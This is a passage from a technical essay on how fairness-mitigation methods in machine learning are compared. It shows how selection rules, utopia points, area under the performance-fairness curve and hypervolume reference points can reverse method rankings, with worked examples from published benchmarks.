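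The first table also compares two ways of rebalancing the training data. Equalising the demographic groups gives an accuracy of 82.3 and a gap of 15.6, while balancing groups and occupations jointly gives 74.7 and 7.4. The first approach has the better (lower) DTO in that table, 0.089 against 0.092. Measured from the second table's utopia point, it would have the worse one, 0.106 against 0.095. DTOs from different teams are therefore comparable only if both teams used the same utopia point.

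A single paper may use more than one reference point. *Balancing the Scales* (2024), which applies reinforcement learning to fair classification, measures from (1, 1) to choose a stopping point within each training run and from the best observed values to choose between settings.

Training a network produces many versions of it, and software such as *fairlib* can select one by DTO or by a constraint. Each point on a performance-fairness curve may therefore reflect an easily overlooked choice among versions from a single run. Comparing whole curves removes the choice between settings but not this choice within a run, unless every saved version is a candidate for the curve.

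### Seven rules and four methods on BIOS

*Fair Enough* contains the most direct test of how much selection matters. Han and colleagues used existing trained models for INLP, ADV, DADV and A-ADV. They applied each of seven rules to validation data to select one setting per method, then measured the DTO of the selected models on test data. The utopia point was (1, 1). Distances are in percentage points, so B's 0.320 would appear as 32.0. The last column, worked out from their validation results, shows which method would have won on the data used for selection.

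| Selection rule | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV | Best on test | Best on validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.9 | A-ADV | A-ADV |
| Highest accuracy | 41.9 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 | INLP | ADV |
| Most accurate, fairness up at least 5 points | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | 39.5 | A-ADV | DADV |
| Most accurate, fairness up at least 10 points | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 39.0 | A-ADV | A-ADV |
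| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 | DADV | DADV |
| Fairest, accuracy down at most 5 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | 40.4 | 43.8 | DADV | ADV |
| Fairest, accuracy down at most 10 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 | ADV | A-ADV |

Each of the four methods comes first on test data under at least one rule. A-ADV is first under three rules and last under three others.

INLP wins when each method's model is selected by highest accuracy, but this is weak evidence of how well INLP works as a mitigation method. The four selected models have almost the same accuracy, so the result depends on how fair each happens to be near the unmitigated end of the curve, and INLP's is the fairest on test data. On validation data, the same model had a fairness of 54.4, tied for the lowest of the four, and the worst DTO.

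INLP falls to last place when the rule demands more fairness, because there is a gap in its range of models. Four of the seven rules select the same INLP model, which has an accuracy of 81.4. The next model the rules select has an accuracy of 53.8 and a fairness of 75.0. Requiring only 5 more points of fairness therefore lowers INLP's accuracy by nearly 28 points. The adversarial methods have models in this gap, and A-ADV meets the same requirement with an accuracy of 70.4 and a fairness of 73.9. A-ADV's lead is partly luck, since its fairness was only 67.4 on validation data, where DADV had the smaller DTO.

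Selecting each method's model by highest fairness produces the largest distances. This rule selects INLP's near-constant classifier and an A-ADV model with a fairness of 99.0 and an accuracy of 37.9. DADV wins with a fairness of 88.6 and an accuracy of 61.8. Its selected model is the least fair of the four on test data, but it wins because the score also counts accuracy, and it gave up the least accuracy.

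Something similar happens when the permitted loss of accuracy grows from 5 to 10 points. The model selected for DADV changes, and accuracy drops from 80.4 to 74.2 while fairness rises only from about 64.7 to 67.0. No ADV model within the new limit is fairer on the validation data, so the selected ADV model stays the same, with an accuracy of 79.1 and a fairness of 64.5. DADV's drop in accuracy therefore puts ADV in first place.

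The table compares the methods by DTO under every selection rule, although someone who selects the fairest model presumably cares about fairness. Each method still wins under one rule when the comparison uses the quantity that rule maximises. INLP then has the highest fairness, and ADV has the highest accuracy, by a tenth of a point. DADV is the most accurate model with 5 more points of fairness, and A-ADV is the most accurate with 10 more.

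A better objection is that some of the reversals might be noise and not recur with new data. The best method on test data differs from the best on validation data under four of the seven rules. Under the smallest-DTO rule, only one point separates A-ADV from DADV, while the fairness of each has a standard deviation of about 7 points across seeds. INLP's missing middle range and the collapse of accuracy at the fairest settings are much larger effects and would be hard to explain by chance.

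The paper that introduced A-ADV gives another example on the same dataset. Han and colleagues compared six mitigation methods this time, selecting each method's fairest model within a 5-point loss of accuracy and then within a 10-point loss. At 5 points, A-ADV came first with a DTO of 42.63, just ahead of its combination with DADV at 42.70. At 10 points, the combination won clearly with 39.11, and A-ADV fell to third with 42.62. FairBatch, which adjusts the mix of training examples during training, had the same model and DTO of 42.86 both times but fell from third to fourth.

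By area, which needs no choice of setting, DADV finishes slightly ahead of A-ADV in *Fair Enough*.

### Evidence from images

The problem extends beyond text. In *MEDFAIR*, a benchmark for medical imaging, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) surveyed the selection rules in 17 papers on fair classification. Five stated no rule. Three reported the trade-off itself, three selected by the result for the worst-off group, and three selected by overall performance or loss. The rest each did something else. One of them reported the best test result separately for each metric, so the accuracy and fairness in its tables may belong to different classifiers.

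Zong and colleagues then tested three rules on ordinary training with no mitigation, usually called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The first picked the model with the best overall performance. The second, minimax Pareto selection, picked the model with the best AUC for the worst-off group from those on the frontier between the groups' AUCs. The third was DTO with different axes. Each axis was one group's AUC, and the utopia point combined the best AUC any model achieved for each group. A model that dominates another in that space does no worse for any group, which is a different condition from being at least as accurate overall and at least as fair.

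They ranked the rules from 1 (best) to 3 on 18 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. The average ranks were:

| Selection rule | Overall AUC | Worst group's AUC | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall performance | 1.56 | 2.53 | 2.29 |
| Smallest DTO | 2.19 | 1.93 | 2.05 |
| Minimax Pareto | 2.29 | 1.49 | 1.65 |

Selecting models by the minimax rule instead of by overall performance requires no new training, and it significantly improved performance for the worst-off group without significantly lowering overall AUC. The benchmark then compared ten mitigation and robustness methods with ERM, using minimax selection for all of them, and none was significantly better than ERM on any of the three measures. So the worst-off group gained significantly from a change of selection rule but not from a change of method.

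The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. On COVID-CT-MD, a set of 305 lung scans, minimax selection raised the AUC of the worst-off age group from 57.0 to 65.0. On a set of 384 eye scans, it lowered that AUC from 98.3 to 91.4. Only a tenth of the COVID scans were set aside for validation, so selection relied on about 30 scans. On CheXpert, with more than 220,000 chest X-rays, the worst-off age group gained only about a third of a point. The experiment also varies the rule for only one method, so it shows that selection affects measured fairness but not that it changes the ranking of methods.

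*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, published in February 2026, provides more useful evidence about reordering. Its benchmark, NH-Fair, selects models by fairness without harm, in two steps. It first picks an ERM baseline by DTO over the groups' accuracies, as *MEDFAIR* did over AUCs. For every other method, it then takes the model with the smallest accuracy gap among those that improve on the baseline for both groups. If there is none, it accepts a model that helps the disadvantaged group at the other's expense, again with the smallest gap. If every model is worse for both groups, it takes the one closest to the baseline.

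The benchmark compares this procedure with simply taking the model of highest overall utility, which means accuracy on five datasets and AUC on the two medical ones, HAM10000 and Fitz17k. It does so for ERM and two other methods. RandAugment alters training images at random, and GroupDRO trains against the loss of the worst-off group. The gaps between groups, in percentage points, were:

| Dataset | ERM, by utility | RandAugment, by utility | GroupDRO, by utility | ERM, by DTO | RandAugment, without harm | GroupDRO, without harm |
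|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 6.90 | 6.82 | **6.32** | 6.76 | 6.80 | **6.31** |
| UTKFace | 2.58 | 2.64 | **2.18** | **2.26** | 2.34 | 2.44 |
| FairFace | **0.87** | 1.70 | 1.64 | 0.87 | 1.44 | **0.60** |
| Facet | 4.89 | 4.46 | **4.09** | 4.31 | **3.78** | 4.08 |
| HAM10000 | 5.30 | 4.63 | **4.33** | **4.11** | 4.99 | 4.98 |
| Fitz17k | 3.01 | **2.52** | 3.55 | 2.92 | 2.51 | **1.92** |
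| Waterbirds | **2.87** | 3.76 | 4.05 | 2.87 | 3.14 | **2.02** |

Bold marks the smallest gap under each approach. The method with the smallest gap changes on six of the seven datasets. On UTKFace, GroupDRO goes from first to last, and on Fitz17k and Waterbirds it goes from last to first. Using the fairness-aware rules never lowered overall accuracy or AUC by more than 1.4 points.

These reversals should be discounted somewhat. The benchmark's paper uses these three methods as examples because the effect of selection was easier to see in them than in others. Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. On UTKFace, ERM's gap has a standard deviation of 0.64 over five runs, while the three methods' gaps differ by less than 0.2 under the fairness-aware rules. Those rules also differ by method, since DTO selects the ERM model and fairness without harm selects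 the other two, and only fairness without harm explicitly favors a small gap.

A model selected as harmless on validation data also does not always remain harmless on test data. On each of the seven datasets, DFR, a method that retrains only a network's last layer, produced a model that beat the baseline for both groups on validation data, but only two of those seven models still did so on test data. RandAugment's selected models beat the baseline for both groups on all seven datasets, on both validation and test data.

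### When a selection rule is legitimate

Anyone who deploys a classifier still has to choose one, and a rule that expresses a real requirement is the right way to do it. If a lender can accept losing at most 5 points of accuracy and wants the fairest model within that limit, it should prefer A's model to B's, because B's lead at 10 points falls outside the limit.

Han and colleagues accept this, and say that selection should depend on the domain. Medicine offers examples of how a domain's requirements could lead to a selection rule. Zong and colleagues argue that when patients compete for a limited number of intensive-care beds, the gap between groups matters most, because a bed given to one patient is unavailable to another. In diagnosis, where a better result for one patient takes nothing from anyone else, they favour doing as well as possible for the worst-off group, since one can close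 a gap by making diagnoses worse for the better-off group. Fairness without harm similarly rests on the duty not to injure patients, although what counts as harm depends on the baseline. A poorly tuned baseline makes it easier for any method to pass, which is why NH-Fair tunes ERM so thoroughly first.

The limits in most comparisons of methods have no such origin. Permitted losses of 5 or 10 points are just round numbers. An author who picks a limit after seeing the results can favour the new method without intending to mislead. If two papers use different limits or utopia points, they choose their winners by different criteria. Using the same rule for every method within a paper removes one source of unfairness, but on BIOS the winner still depended on which of the seven rules was used, even though each rule treated all four methods alike.

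Researchers who propose a new method also rarely know who will use it. Some users can give up 2 points of accuracy and others 15. A table with one model per method is useful only to those whose requirement matches the rule used to choose the models.

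## Computing the area under the performance-fairness curve

In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues propose comparing methods by the area under the whole curve, which they call AUC-PFC. A larger area is better. Let $a(f)$ be the accuracy a method offers to someone who requires a fairness of at least $f$. Over a range of requirements from $f_{\min}$ to $f_{\max}$,

$$\text{AUC-PFC} = \int_{f_{\min}}^{f_{\max}} a(f)\,df.$$

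If straight lines join the operating points, the region under the curve is a row of trapezoids. With $n$ points in order of fairness, the area is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (f_{i+1}-f_i)\,\frac{a_i+a_{i+1}}{2}.$$

### The calculation for A and B

Each trapezoid for methods A and B is 0.10 wide, and its average height is the mean of the accuracies at its two sides.

| Fairness range | A: mean accuracy | A: area | B: mean accuracy | B: area |
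|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.810 | 0.0810 | 0.800 | 0.0800 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.770 | 0.0770 | 0.765 | 0.0765 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.670 | 0.0670 | 0.705 | 0.0705 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.450 | 0.0450 | 0.480 | 0.0480 |
| Total | | **0.2700** | | **0.2750** |

B wins by 0.005. A gains 0.0015 over the first two rows and loses 0.0065 over the last two.

The sum weights each model's accuracy by half the distance between its two neighbours on the fairness axis. Ten nearly identical classifiers therefore have about as much weight together as one would alone, while a model far from both neighbours has a large weight.

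Staircase interpolation gives smaller areas, 0.244 for A and 0.249 for B. B's lead stays at 0.005 only because the two curves share both endpoints and their models are evenly spaced. Replacing B's second model with a mixture of its first and third raises B's trapezoid area slightly, to 0.2755.

### The area as an average

Dividing the area by the width of the range, 0.40, gives the average accuracy, which is 0.675 for A and 0.6875 for B. Suppose many users each require a different minimum fairness, spread evenly between 0.60 and 1.00, and each uses the most accurate point on the curve that meets their requirement. On average, they would get 67.5 per cent of cases right with method A and 68.75 per cent with method B.

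AUC-PFC thus replaces a selection rule with an equal weighting of requirements. This weighting is a judgement about what users need, and it may not suit any particular user. A quarter of the weight falls on requirements above 0.90, where A's accuracy drops from 0.60 to 0.30 and every point on either curve is a mixture with the constant classifier. This range accounts for 0.003 of B's 0.005 lead. Yet A is more accurate than B for every requirement between 0.60 and about 0.77, which covers about 40 per cent of the imagined users.

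With accuracy on the horizontal axis instead, the areas over accuracies from 0.30 to 0.82 are 0.462 for A and 0.467 for B. B still leads because both versions of the area include the same region between the curve and the corner at (0.60, 0.30), which has an area of 0.150 for A and 0.155 for B. The versions differ only in the strip beneath that region, which is the same for two methods with the same end points. Dividing by the new width of 0.52 gives average fairness instead of average accuracy. The averages are 0.888 for A and 0.898 for B if the required accuracy is spread evenly between 0.30 and 0.82. A's curve has an area of 0.462 with accuracy on the horizontal axis and 0.270 with fairness there, so readers need to know which axis is which.

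### What no longer has to be chosen

Comparing areas removes the need to pick one operating point per method. Nobody has to decide whether a loss of 5 or 10 points of accuracy is acceptable, so that decision can no longer reverse the ranking of A and B.

The area also depends on the choice of metrics. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) also uses BIOS, but it measures gaps between two groups, men and women, whereas *Fair Enough* uses four groups. The same network would have a different fairness score in each paper, so the areas would not be comparable, even though both papers use an unweighted quadratic mean over the same 28 occupations.

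The ranking of methods can also depend on the dataset. Han and colleagues varied the make-up of the training data for classifying tweets as happy or sad. When the two labels were equally common, most of the eight mitigation methods performed about equally well, however strongly the labels were tied to the writers' ethnicity. When 90 per cent of the training tweets were happy, two methods consistently had the best accuracy and DTO: reweighting the training examples, and a penalty that pulls the loss for each class and group towards the overall loss. These results come from single models selected by DTO, but areas measured on one dataset may also rank the methods differently from areas measured on another.

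The sweep and the fairness range still affect the result. If the comparison of A and B stopped at a fairness of 0.80, A would have the larger area, at 0.158 to B's 0.1565.

### The area as distance from the utopia point

Han and colleagues derive AUC-PFC differently, by adding up DTO over the whole curve instead of measuring it for one model. A ray starts at the utopia point and turns through a right angle, from parallel to one axis to parallel to the other. At each angle $\theta$, it meets the curve at a distance of $\text{DTO}(\theta)$. The ray sweeps over the region between the curve and the utopia point, which is smaller for a better method. Han and colleagues describe this calculation as equivalent to subtracting the area under the method's curve from the area under an ideal one.

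The idea is sound, but the formula in the paper's appendix does not calculate that region's area. It gives

$$\int_0^{\pi/2} \text{DTO}(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

whereas the area in polar coordinates is

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_0^{\pi/2} \text{DTO}(\theta)^2\,d\theta.$$

DTO is squared because the ray covers a thin triangle as it turns through a tiny angle $d\theta$. The triangle's length is DTO and its width at the far end is DTO × $d\theta$, so its area is $\frac{1}{2}\,\text{DTO}^2\,d\theta$.

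The two integrals can rank methods differently. Take two invented methods with two models each, joined by a staircase. The first method has a perfectly accurate model with a fairness of 0.90 and a perfectly fair one with an accuracy of 0.10. Its region of shortfall is a rectangle, 0.1 wide and 0.9 high, in the corner next to (1, 1). The second method's models are at (0.71, 1.00) and (1.00, 0.71), which leaves a square of 0.29 by 0.29. For a rectangle of width $w$ and height $h$, the paper's integral comes to

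$$w\,\text{arsinh}(h/w) + h\,\text{arsinh}(w/h),$$

where arsinh is the inverse hyperbolic sine.

| | 0.1 by 0.9 | 0.29 by 0.29 | Smaller shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the region | 0.090 | 0.084 | second method |
| Integral of DTO | 0.389 | 0.511 | first method |

The tall rectangle reaches about 0.9 from the utopia point, but only within a narrow angle. Squaring makes those long distances count for much more, so the first method does worse by area.

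Both integrals rank A and B in the same order. Measured from (1, 1), the integral of DTO is 0.455 for A and 0.443 for B, and the polar areas are 0.094 and 0.089. The mistake seems to be confined to the formula, because the scores the paper reports for BIOS match ordinary areas, as the reconstruction below shows. Anyone who implements the metric should either use the trapezoids or square the distances before integrating and halve the result.

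### Moving the utopia point

DTO rankings can change when the utopia point moves, as they did in *Balancing out Bias*. Han and colleagues state that AUC-PFC does not have this problem, because raising the utopia point's accuracy from 0.82 (the unmitigated model's accuracy) to 1 adds the same triangle for every method.

This is true of A and B. The triangle's corners are the old utopia point, the new one and the most accurate model on the curve. Its area is

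$$\frac{1}{2} \times (1 - 0.82) \times (1 - f_0),$$

where $f_0$ is the fairness of that most accurate model. Both methods have an $f_0$ of 0.60, so both gain 0.036.

If the curves start at different levels of fairness, the triangles differ, and the ranking can change. Suppose a method C has models at (0.70, 0.82), (0.90, 0.62) and (1.00, 0.30). Its triangle has an area of only 0.027.

| Utopia point (fairness, accuracy) | B: area of shortfall | C: area of shortfall | Better method |
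|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.82) | 0.053 | 0.056 | B |
| (1.00, 1.00) | 0.089 | 0.083 | C |

Giving every curve the same range fixes this. Here, that means extending C's curve to the left as a flat line at 0.82. C's shortfall from (1, 1) then becomes 0.092, and B is ahead whichever utopia point is used. The areas under the curves can also be computed directly, without a utopia point. Over the range from 0.60 to 1.00, they are 0.275 for B and 0.272 for C.

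On BIOS the effect is small. The most accurate A-ADV and INLP models are less than four points of fairness apart, so their triangles differ in area by about 0.003. That difference would be about a third of a point on the scale of the published scores, where INLP is more than four points below A-ADV.

### How much a difference in area is worth

Area is a product of accuracy and fairness, so small differences are hard to interpret. Han and colleagues treat an improvement of 0.0001 as equivalent to one percentage point on both axes, because 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

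The paper's figure of 0.0001 is the area of a square with sides of one percentage point. If every model on A's curve became one point more accurate and one point fairer, the area would grow by about 0.009, some 90 times that figure. Raising the curve by 0.01 over a width of 0.40 adds 0.004, and moving it to the right by 0.01 adds about 0.005 more, after cutting off the part beyond a fairness of 1. Even if only A's second model improved by one point on both axes, from (0.70, 0.80) to (0.71, 0.81), the area would grow by 0.0014.

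The conversion would make small leads look much larger than they are. B's lead of 0.005 would count as 50 such improvements, although it amounts to an average of only 1.25 points of accuracy. Dividing a difference in area by the width of the range is safer, because the result is in the units of the vertical axis.

### The scores on BIOS

*Fair Enough* reports one area for each of the four methods it compares on BIOS. The published scores are the areas multiplied by 100, so 44.5 means an area of 0.445.

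| Method | Published AUC-PFC | Reconstructed area | Average fairness over the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DADV | 44.5 | 44.6 | 86.2 |
| A-ADV | 44.0 | 44.0 | 85.5 |
| ADV | 43.6 | 43.7 | 84.3 |
| INLP | 39.8 | 39.9 | 77.3 |

These scores cannot be areas over the whole unit square, in which both axes run from 0 to 1. The unmitigated model has an accuracy of about 0.81 and a fairness of about 0.59, so it alone would cover an area of 0.81 × 0.59, or about 0.48. All four published scores are lower. Han and colleagues must have measured the area over only part of the square, but the paper does not state which part.

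Han and colleagues' appendix lists the test accuracy and fairness of every model that the seven selection rules picked, which is enough to infer the range. The reconstructed areas in the table come from joining these models with straight lines, with accuracy on the horizontal axis. Each curve runs from a constant classifier, with an accuracy of 0.298 and a fairness of 1, to the method's most accurate model, with an accuracy of about 0.81. All four areas are within about a tenth of a point of the published scores. With fairness on the horizontal axis, A-ADV's area would be only about 26. Han, Shen and colleagues also put performance on the horizontal axis in their paper on *fairlib*, the toolkit used for these experiments.

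So the accuracy range is very probably 0.30 to 0.81. This is an inference, and a team adding a fifth method to the table would have to rely on it.

On this reading, the scores reflect average fairness when the required accuracy is spread evenly between 30 and 81 per cent. DADV's half-point lead over A-ADV corresponds to a little under one point of average fairness, which is small enough that it needs checking against the variation between seeds. INLP trails DADV by about nine points of average fairness. It is clearly last by area, although it had the best DTO when each method was represented by its most accurate model.

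The reconstruction also shows that much of each area comes from parts of the curve with few models. DADV's fairest selected model has an accuracy of 61.8 per cent, so the match with the published score suggests that Han and colleagues added the constant classifier to its curve. The area under the straight line from that model to the constant classifier is about two thirds of DADV's total. For A-ADV, a similar share lies under a single line between models with accuracies of 37.9 and 69.7 per cent. Few users would want an occupation classifier with an accuracy below 60 per cent when an unmitigated one reaches 81 per cent, yet that part of the range has the most weight in the score.

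The accurate end of the curve has a smaller problem. DADV's most accurate model is 0.2 points more accurate than A-ADV's, which makes DADV's curve slightly longer. About a fifth of DADV's lead comes from this difference, and that fifth would disappear if all the curves started from the same unmitigated model.

### Partial areas

For users who cannot accept very low accuracy or fairness, Han and colleagues propose a partial AUC-PFC, which counts only the part of the region under the curve that satisfies a minimum accuracy, a minimum fairness or a maximum DTO. Their illustrations use an accuracy above 0.49, a fairness above 0.68 and a DTO below 0.60. On a plot with fairness on the horizontal axis, a minimum accuracy cuts the region along a horizontal line, and a minimum fairness cuts it along a vertical line. A maximum DTO keeps only the part of the region inside a circle centered on the utopia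 point.

For A and B, with the utopia point at (1, 1), some partial areas are:

| Condition | A | B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2700 | 0.2750 | B |
| Accuracy at least 0.60 | 0.0450 | 0.0475 | B |
| Accuracy at least 0.70 | 0.0186 | 0.0179 | A |
| Fairness at least 0.80 | 0.1120 | 0.1185 | B |
| DTO at most 0.40 | 0.0139 | 0.0164 | B |

Partial areas are useful when a real requirement rules out part of the curve. A lender who can't accept an accuracy below 0.70 doesn't benefit from B's advantage at the fairest settings, and the partial area correctly ranks A first. But choosing the limit gives an author back some of the freedom that AUC-PFC was meant to remove, since moving it from 0.60 to 0.70 changes the winner. An author who tries several limits and reports one can favour a method just as easily as by picking single models. Partial areas are also comparable only when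 every method has the same limit, and their sizes can't be interpreted without knowing it. A's 0.0186 is small because the limit leaves only a small region to measure.

A limit also changes the picture on BIOS. Applied to the reconstructed curves, again with accuracy on the horizontal axis and areas multiplied by 100, minimum accuracies give:

| Minimum accuracy | DADV | A-ADV | ADV | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
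| None | 44.6 | 44.0 | 43.7 | 39.9 |
| 0.49 | 26.0 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 22.6 |
| 0.70 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 7.4 |

DADV ranks first throughout, but INLP's deficit shrinks to almost nothing at 0.70. About two thirds of that deficit came from accuracies between 0.49 and 0.70, most of which fall in a gap where INLP has no models.

INLP's area of 7.4 depends on how the points are joined, because nearly all of its curve above 0.70 consists of random mixtures of models. If random decisions are unacceptable, joining the points with a staircase instead gives INLP 7.1 and DADV 7.5. That 0.4 gap averages between three and four points of fairness over accuracies from 0.70 to 0.81.

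## Setting the reference point, range and weights

Requiring a minimum accuracy is one way to keep nearly useless classifiers from determining the result of a comparison. Other area scores do this through the corner they measure from, the range of gaps they cover, or the weight they give each gap. These choices can change which method scores best, but papers often mention them in only one sentence.

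### Hypervolume

Hypervolume comes from the study of optimisation with several objectives. It is the most popular measure of a whole set of solutions, according to Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*. To calculate it, one picks a reference point in the poor corner of the plot, draws a rectangle from there to each operating point, and measures the area that the rectangles cover together, counting overlaps once. For models with fairness $f_i$ and accuracy $a_i$, and a reference point $(r_f, r_a)$,

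$$HV = \text{area}\left(\bigcup_i\, [r_f, f_i] \times [r_a, a_i]\right).$$

If the models are all on the frontier, in order of increasing fairness, the union splits into vertical strips:

$$HV = \sum_i (f_i - f_{i-1})(a_i - r_a), \qquad f_0 = r_f.$$

With the reference point at a fairness of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0, A's strips have areas of 0.080, 0.074, 0.060 and 0.030, which total 0.244. B's have areas of 0.078, 0.075, 0.066 and 0.030, which total 0.249. These totals equal the staircase version of AUC-PFC, so hypervolume includes only trained classifiers, not random mixtures of them.

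The main theoretical attraction of the hypervolume is that it agrees strictly with domination. One set of models dominates another if each model in the second set has a counterpart in the first that is at least as good on both axes, and the reverse is not true. The first set then always has the larger hypervolume, because every rectangle of the second set fits inside a rectangle of the first, and at least one rectangle of the first covers area that the second set does not.

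The smallest DTO lacks this property, since it stays the same when A's accuracy at a fairness of 0.90 rises from 0.60 to 0.65. That improvement raises A's hypervolume from 0.244 to 0.249, the same as B's. Areas under straight lines can lack the property too. Deleting B's second model leaves fewer models to choose from and lowers B's hypervolume from 0.249 to 0.246, but it slightly raises B's straight-line area.

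A larger hypervolume does not imply dominance. B has the larger hypervolume, but A has the better model at a fairness of 0.70.

Hypervolume is also more sensitive than a straight-line area to how many settings are tried for each method. Suppose a finer sweep found four more models for A, each halfway between two neighbouring models and so no better than a random mixture of them. A's straight-line area would stay at 0.270, but its hypervolume would rise from 0.244 to 0.257, overtaking B's 0.249.

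### How the reference point can reverse a ranking

Raising the reference accuracy from 0 to 0.75 puts A ahead. Of A's models, only the second still has a rectangle with any area, 0.10 wide and 0.05 high, so A scores 0.005. B scores 0.003, all from its second model, because its third has an accuracy of exactly 0.75 and adds nothing. With the reference fairness fixed at 0.60, the lead changes at a reference accuracy of 0.65. Below that, B's model with a fairness of 0.90 adds enough area for B to win.

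With a reference point this high, the hypervolume can also disagree with domination, because improvements below an accuracy of 0.75 don't change it. The same problem occurs along the edges. Each method's most accurate model has a fairness of 0.60, so its rectangle has no width when the reference fairness is also 0.60. Raising that model's accuracy to 0.84 would not change the hypervolume. This is a good reason to place the reference point slightly beyond the worst observed values, which Karl and colleagues describe as common practice.

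The drawback of lowering the reference point much further is that the area depends more on the method's most accurate and fairest models and less on the models between them. Lowering the reference fairness by 0.10 adds a strip whose height depends only on the most accurate model, and lowering the reference accuracy by 0.10 adds a strip whose length depends only on the fairest model.

A and B share their extreme models, so this cannot change their ranking. I instead compare B with an invented method D that has models at (0.70, 0.80), (0.80, 0.78) and (0.90, 0.70). D is more accurate than B at each of those levels of fairness.

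| Reference point (fairness, accuracy) | B | D | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.30), the worst observed values | 0.129 | 0.138 | D |
| (0.10, −0.20), the same values less 0.50 | 0.839 | 0.788 | B |

In the second row, B leads by 0.051, of which 0.050 comes from the constant classifier at the fair end of its curve. Anyone could add that classifier to D, which would shrink B's lead to 0.001. A distant reference point is therefore much safer if all the curves have the same endpoints.

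### Fixed, observed and tilted reference points

Recent papers follow quite different conventions. The simplest is to use a fixed corner as the reference point. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) measures the area from the point where the error and the fairness gap are both 1, which means accuracy and fairness are both 0. A method's score then doesn't depend on which other methods are compared, but most of the area is common to all of them. A and B score 0.736 and 0.741 from this corner, and the unmitigated model's rectangle accounts for 0.492 of each score.

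Saini and colleagues compared three ways of weighting the training examples for a random forest. One gives every example the same weight, one calculates weights from the make-up of the data, and one uses a genetic algorithm to search for weights that make the model both accurate and fair. They trained 1,000 models per method on each of 20 splits of 11 datasets. The evolved weights had a significantly larger hypervolume than both alternatives on ten datasets when the axes were accuracy and demographic parity, but on only two when the fairness axis measured differences in false negative rates.

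The comparison gives the evolved weights an advantage. The other two approaches each use a single set of weights, so their 1,000 models differ only in the random seed and tend to lie close together. The genetic algorithm tries many sets of weights and is designed to keep a varied population. Some of its larger hypervolume must come from varying the weights, whatever the quality of the individual models.

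d'Alosio and Moussa (2026), in *FairRF*, use observed values instead. They take the worst value of each metric across all the frontiers and add a margin of 0.5. FairRF searches for good settings of a random forest while flipping the protected attribute in a varying share of the training data. To check the choice of a random forest, they ran the same search with four other kinds of classifier on eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute. The random forest had the highest mean hypervolume on five of the eight, counting one tie, and was significantly better in 21 of 32 pairwise comparisons. Logistic regression beat it on two, including the Adult data with sex as the protected attribute, by 0.245 to 0.230.

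A margin of 0.5 is large for metrics that run from 0 to 1, and it should favour classifiers with extreme models, as it favoured B over D. But the published scores do not fit the description. If the axes are the raw accuracy and demographic parity gap that the search optimises, every model is at least 0.5 better than the reference point on both, so every hypervolume must be at least 0.25. Of the 40 mean scores, 38 are below 0.25, and the lowest is 0.036. The scores probably come from a different margin or from rescaled axes, and another team could not reproduce them from the description alone.

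In *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present CPT, a method that trains a model to match a requested ratio of fairness loss to classification loss. They argue that plain hypervolume treats the two objectives equally, although fairness is harder to optimise. They therefore set the reference point at (2, 1), which is "more favorable to fairness".

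They do not say which coordinate is which, so the tilt may not work as intended. To favour fairness, the reference point has to move further out along the classification axis, which gives extra credit to the fairest model. Moving it further out along the fairness axis gives extra credit to the most accurate model, as the strips above show, so if the 2 belongs to the fairness loss, the score favours accuracy.

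Du and colleagues tested CPT on toxic comments, with race as the protected attribute, and on biographies from five medical occupations, with gender as the protected attribute. Each method produced models for the same six requested ratios, except where it could not follow them.

| Method | Biographies | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of losses | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| MGDA | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| PMTL | 0.45 | 0.69 |
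| EPO | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| CPT without gradient pruning | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| CPT | 0.54 | 0.73 |

MGDA, PMTL and EPO are earlier methods for optimising several objectives by gradient descent. The low scores in the first two rows are informative, because MGDA reached essentially the same trade-off wherever it started. CPT leads EPO by only 0.01 on each dataset, based on four random seeds and with no standard deviations. A lead that small could easily depend on the reference point, and the paper reports no results from another one.

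### Inverted hypervolume

All of these hypervolumes ignore dominated models, but someone who adjusts the trade-off on a deployed system may end up with one. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) therefore adds a second score, inverted hypervolume, which uses the same union of rectangles but measures from the best corner. A poor model is far from that corner on both axes and has a large rectangle, so smaller scores are better.

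Measured from (1, 1), A's inverted hypervolume is 0.104 and B's is 0.099, where lower is better. Suppose one of B's settings also produced a dominated model with a fairness of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.66. B's ordinary hypervolume would not change, but its inverted hypervolume would rise to 0.136, which is worse than A's. The score is a useful warning if users will choose settings without retesting them. It is less relevant if the developer can first remove the bad settings using validation data. Every method needs to be tested with the same number of settings, because adding a rectangle to a union never shrinks it, so extra settings can raise a method's inverted hypervolume but never lower it.

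Sakata and Fukuchi's method, GFB, trains a network so that moving the decision thresholds afterwards reduces accuracy less. They compared it with EPO; FairBiNN, which trains separate parts of a network for accuracy and fairness; FairBayes, which adjusts thresholds without the special training; and YOTO, the single network that takes the penalty weight as an input. They used ten settings and five runs per dataset for each method, with accuracy and demographic parity as the axes. The table gives mean hypervolume followed by mean inverted hypervolume.

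| Dataset | EPO | FairBiNN | YOTO | FairBayes | GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.773 / 0.456 | 0.692 / 0.383 | 0.607 / 0.322 | 0.726 / 0.262 | **0.820 / 0.227** |
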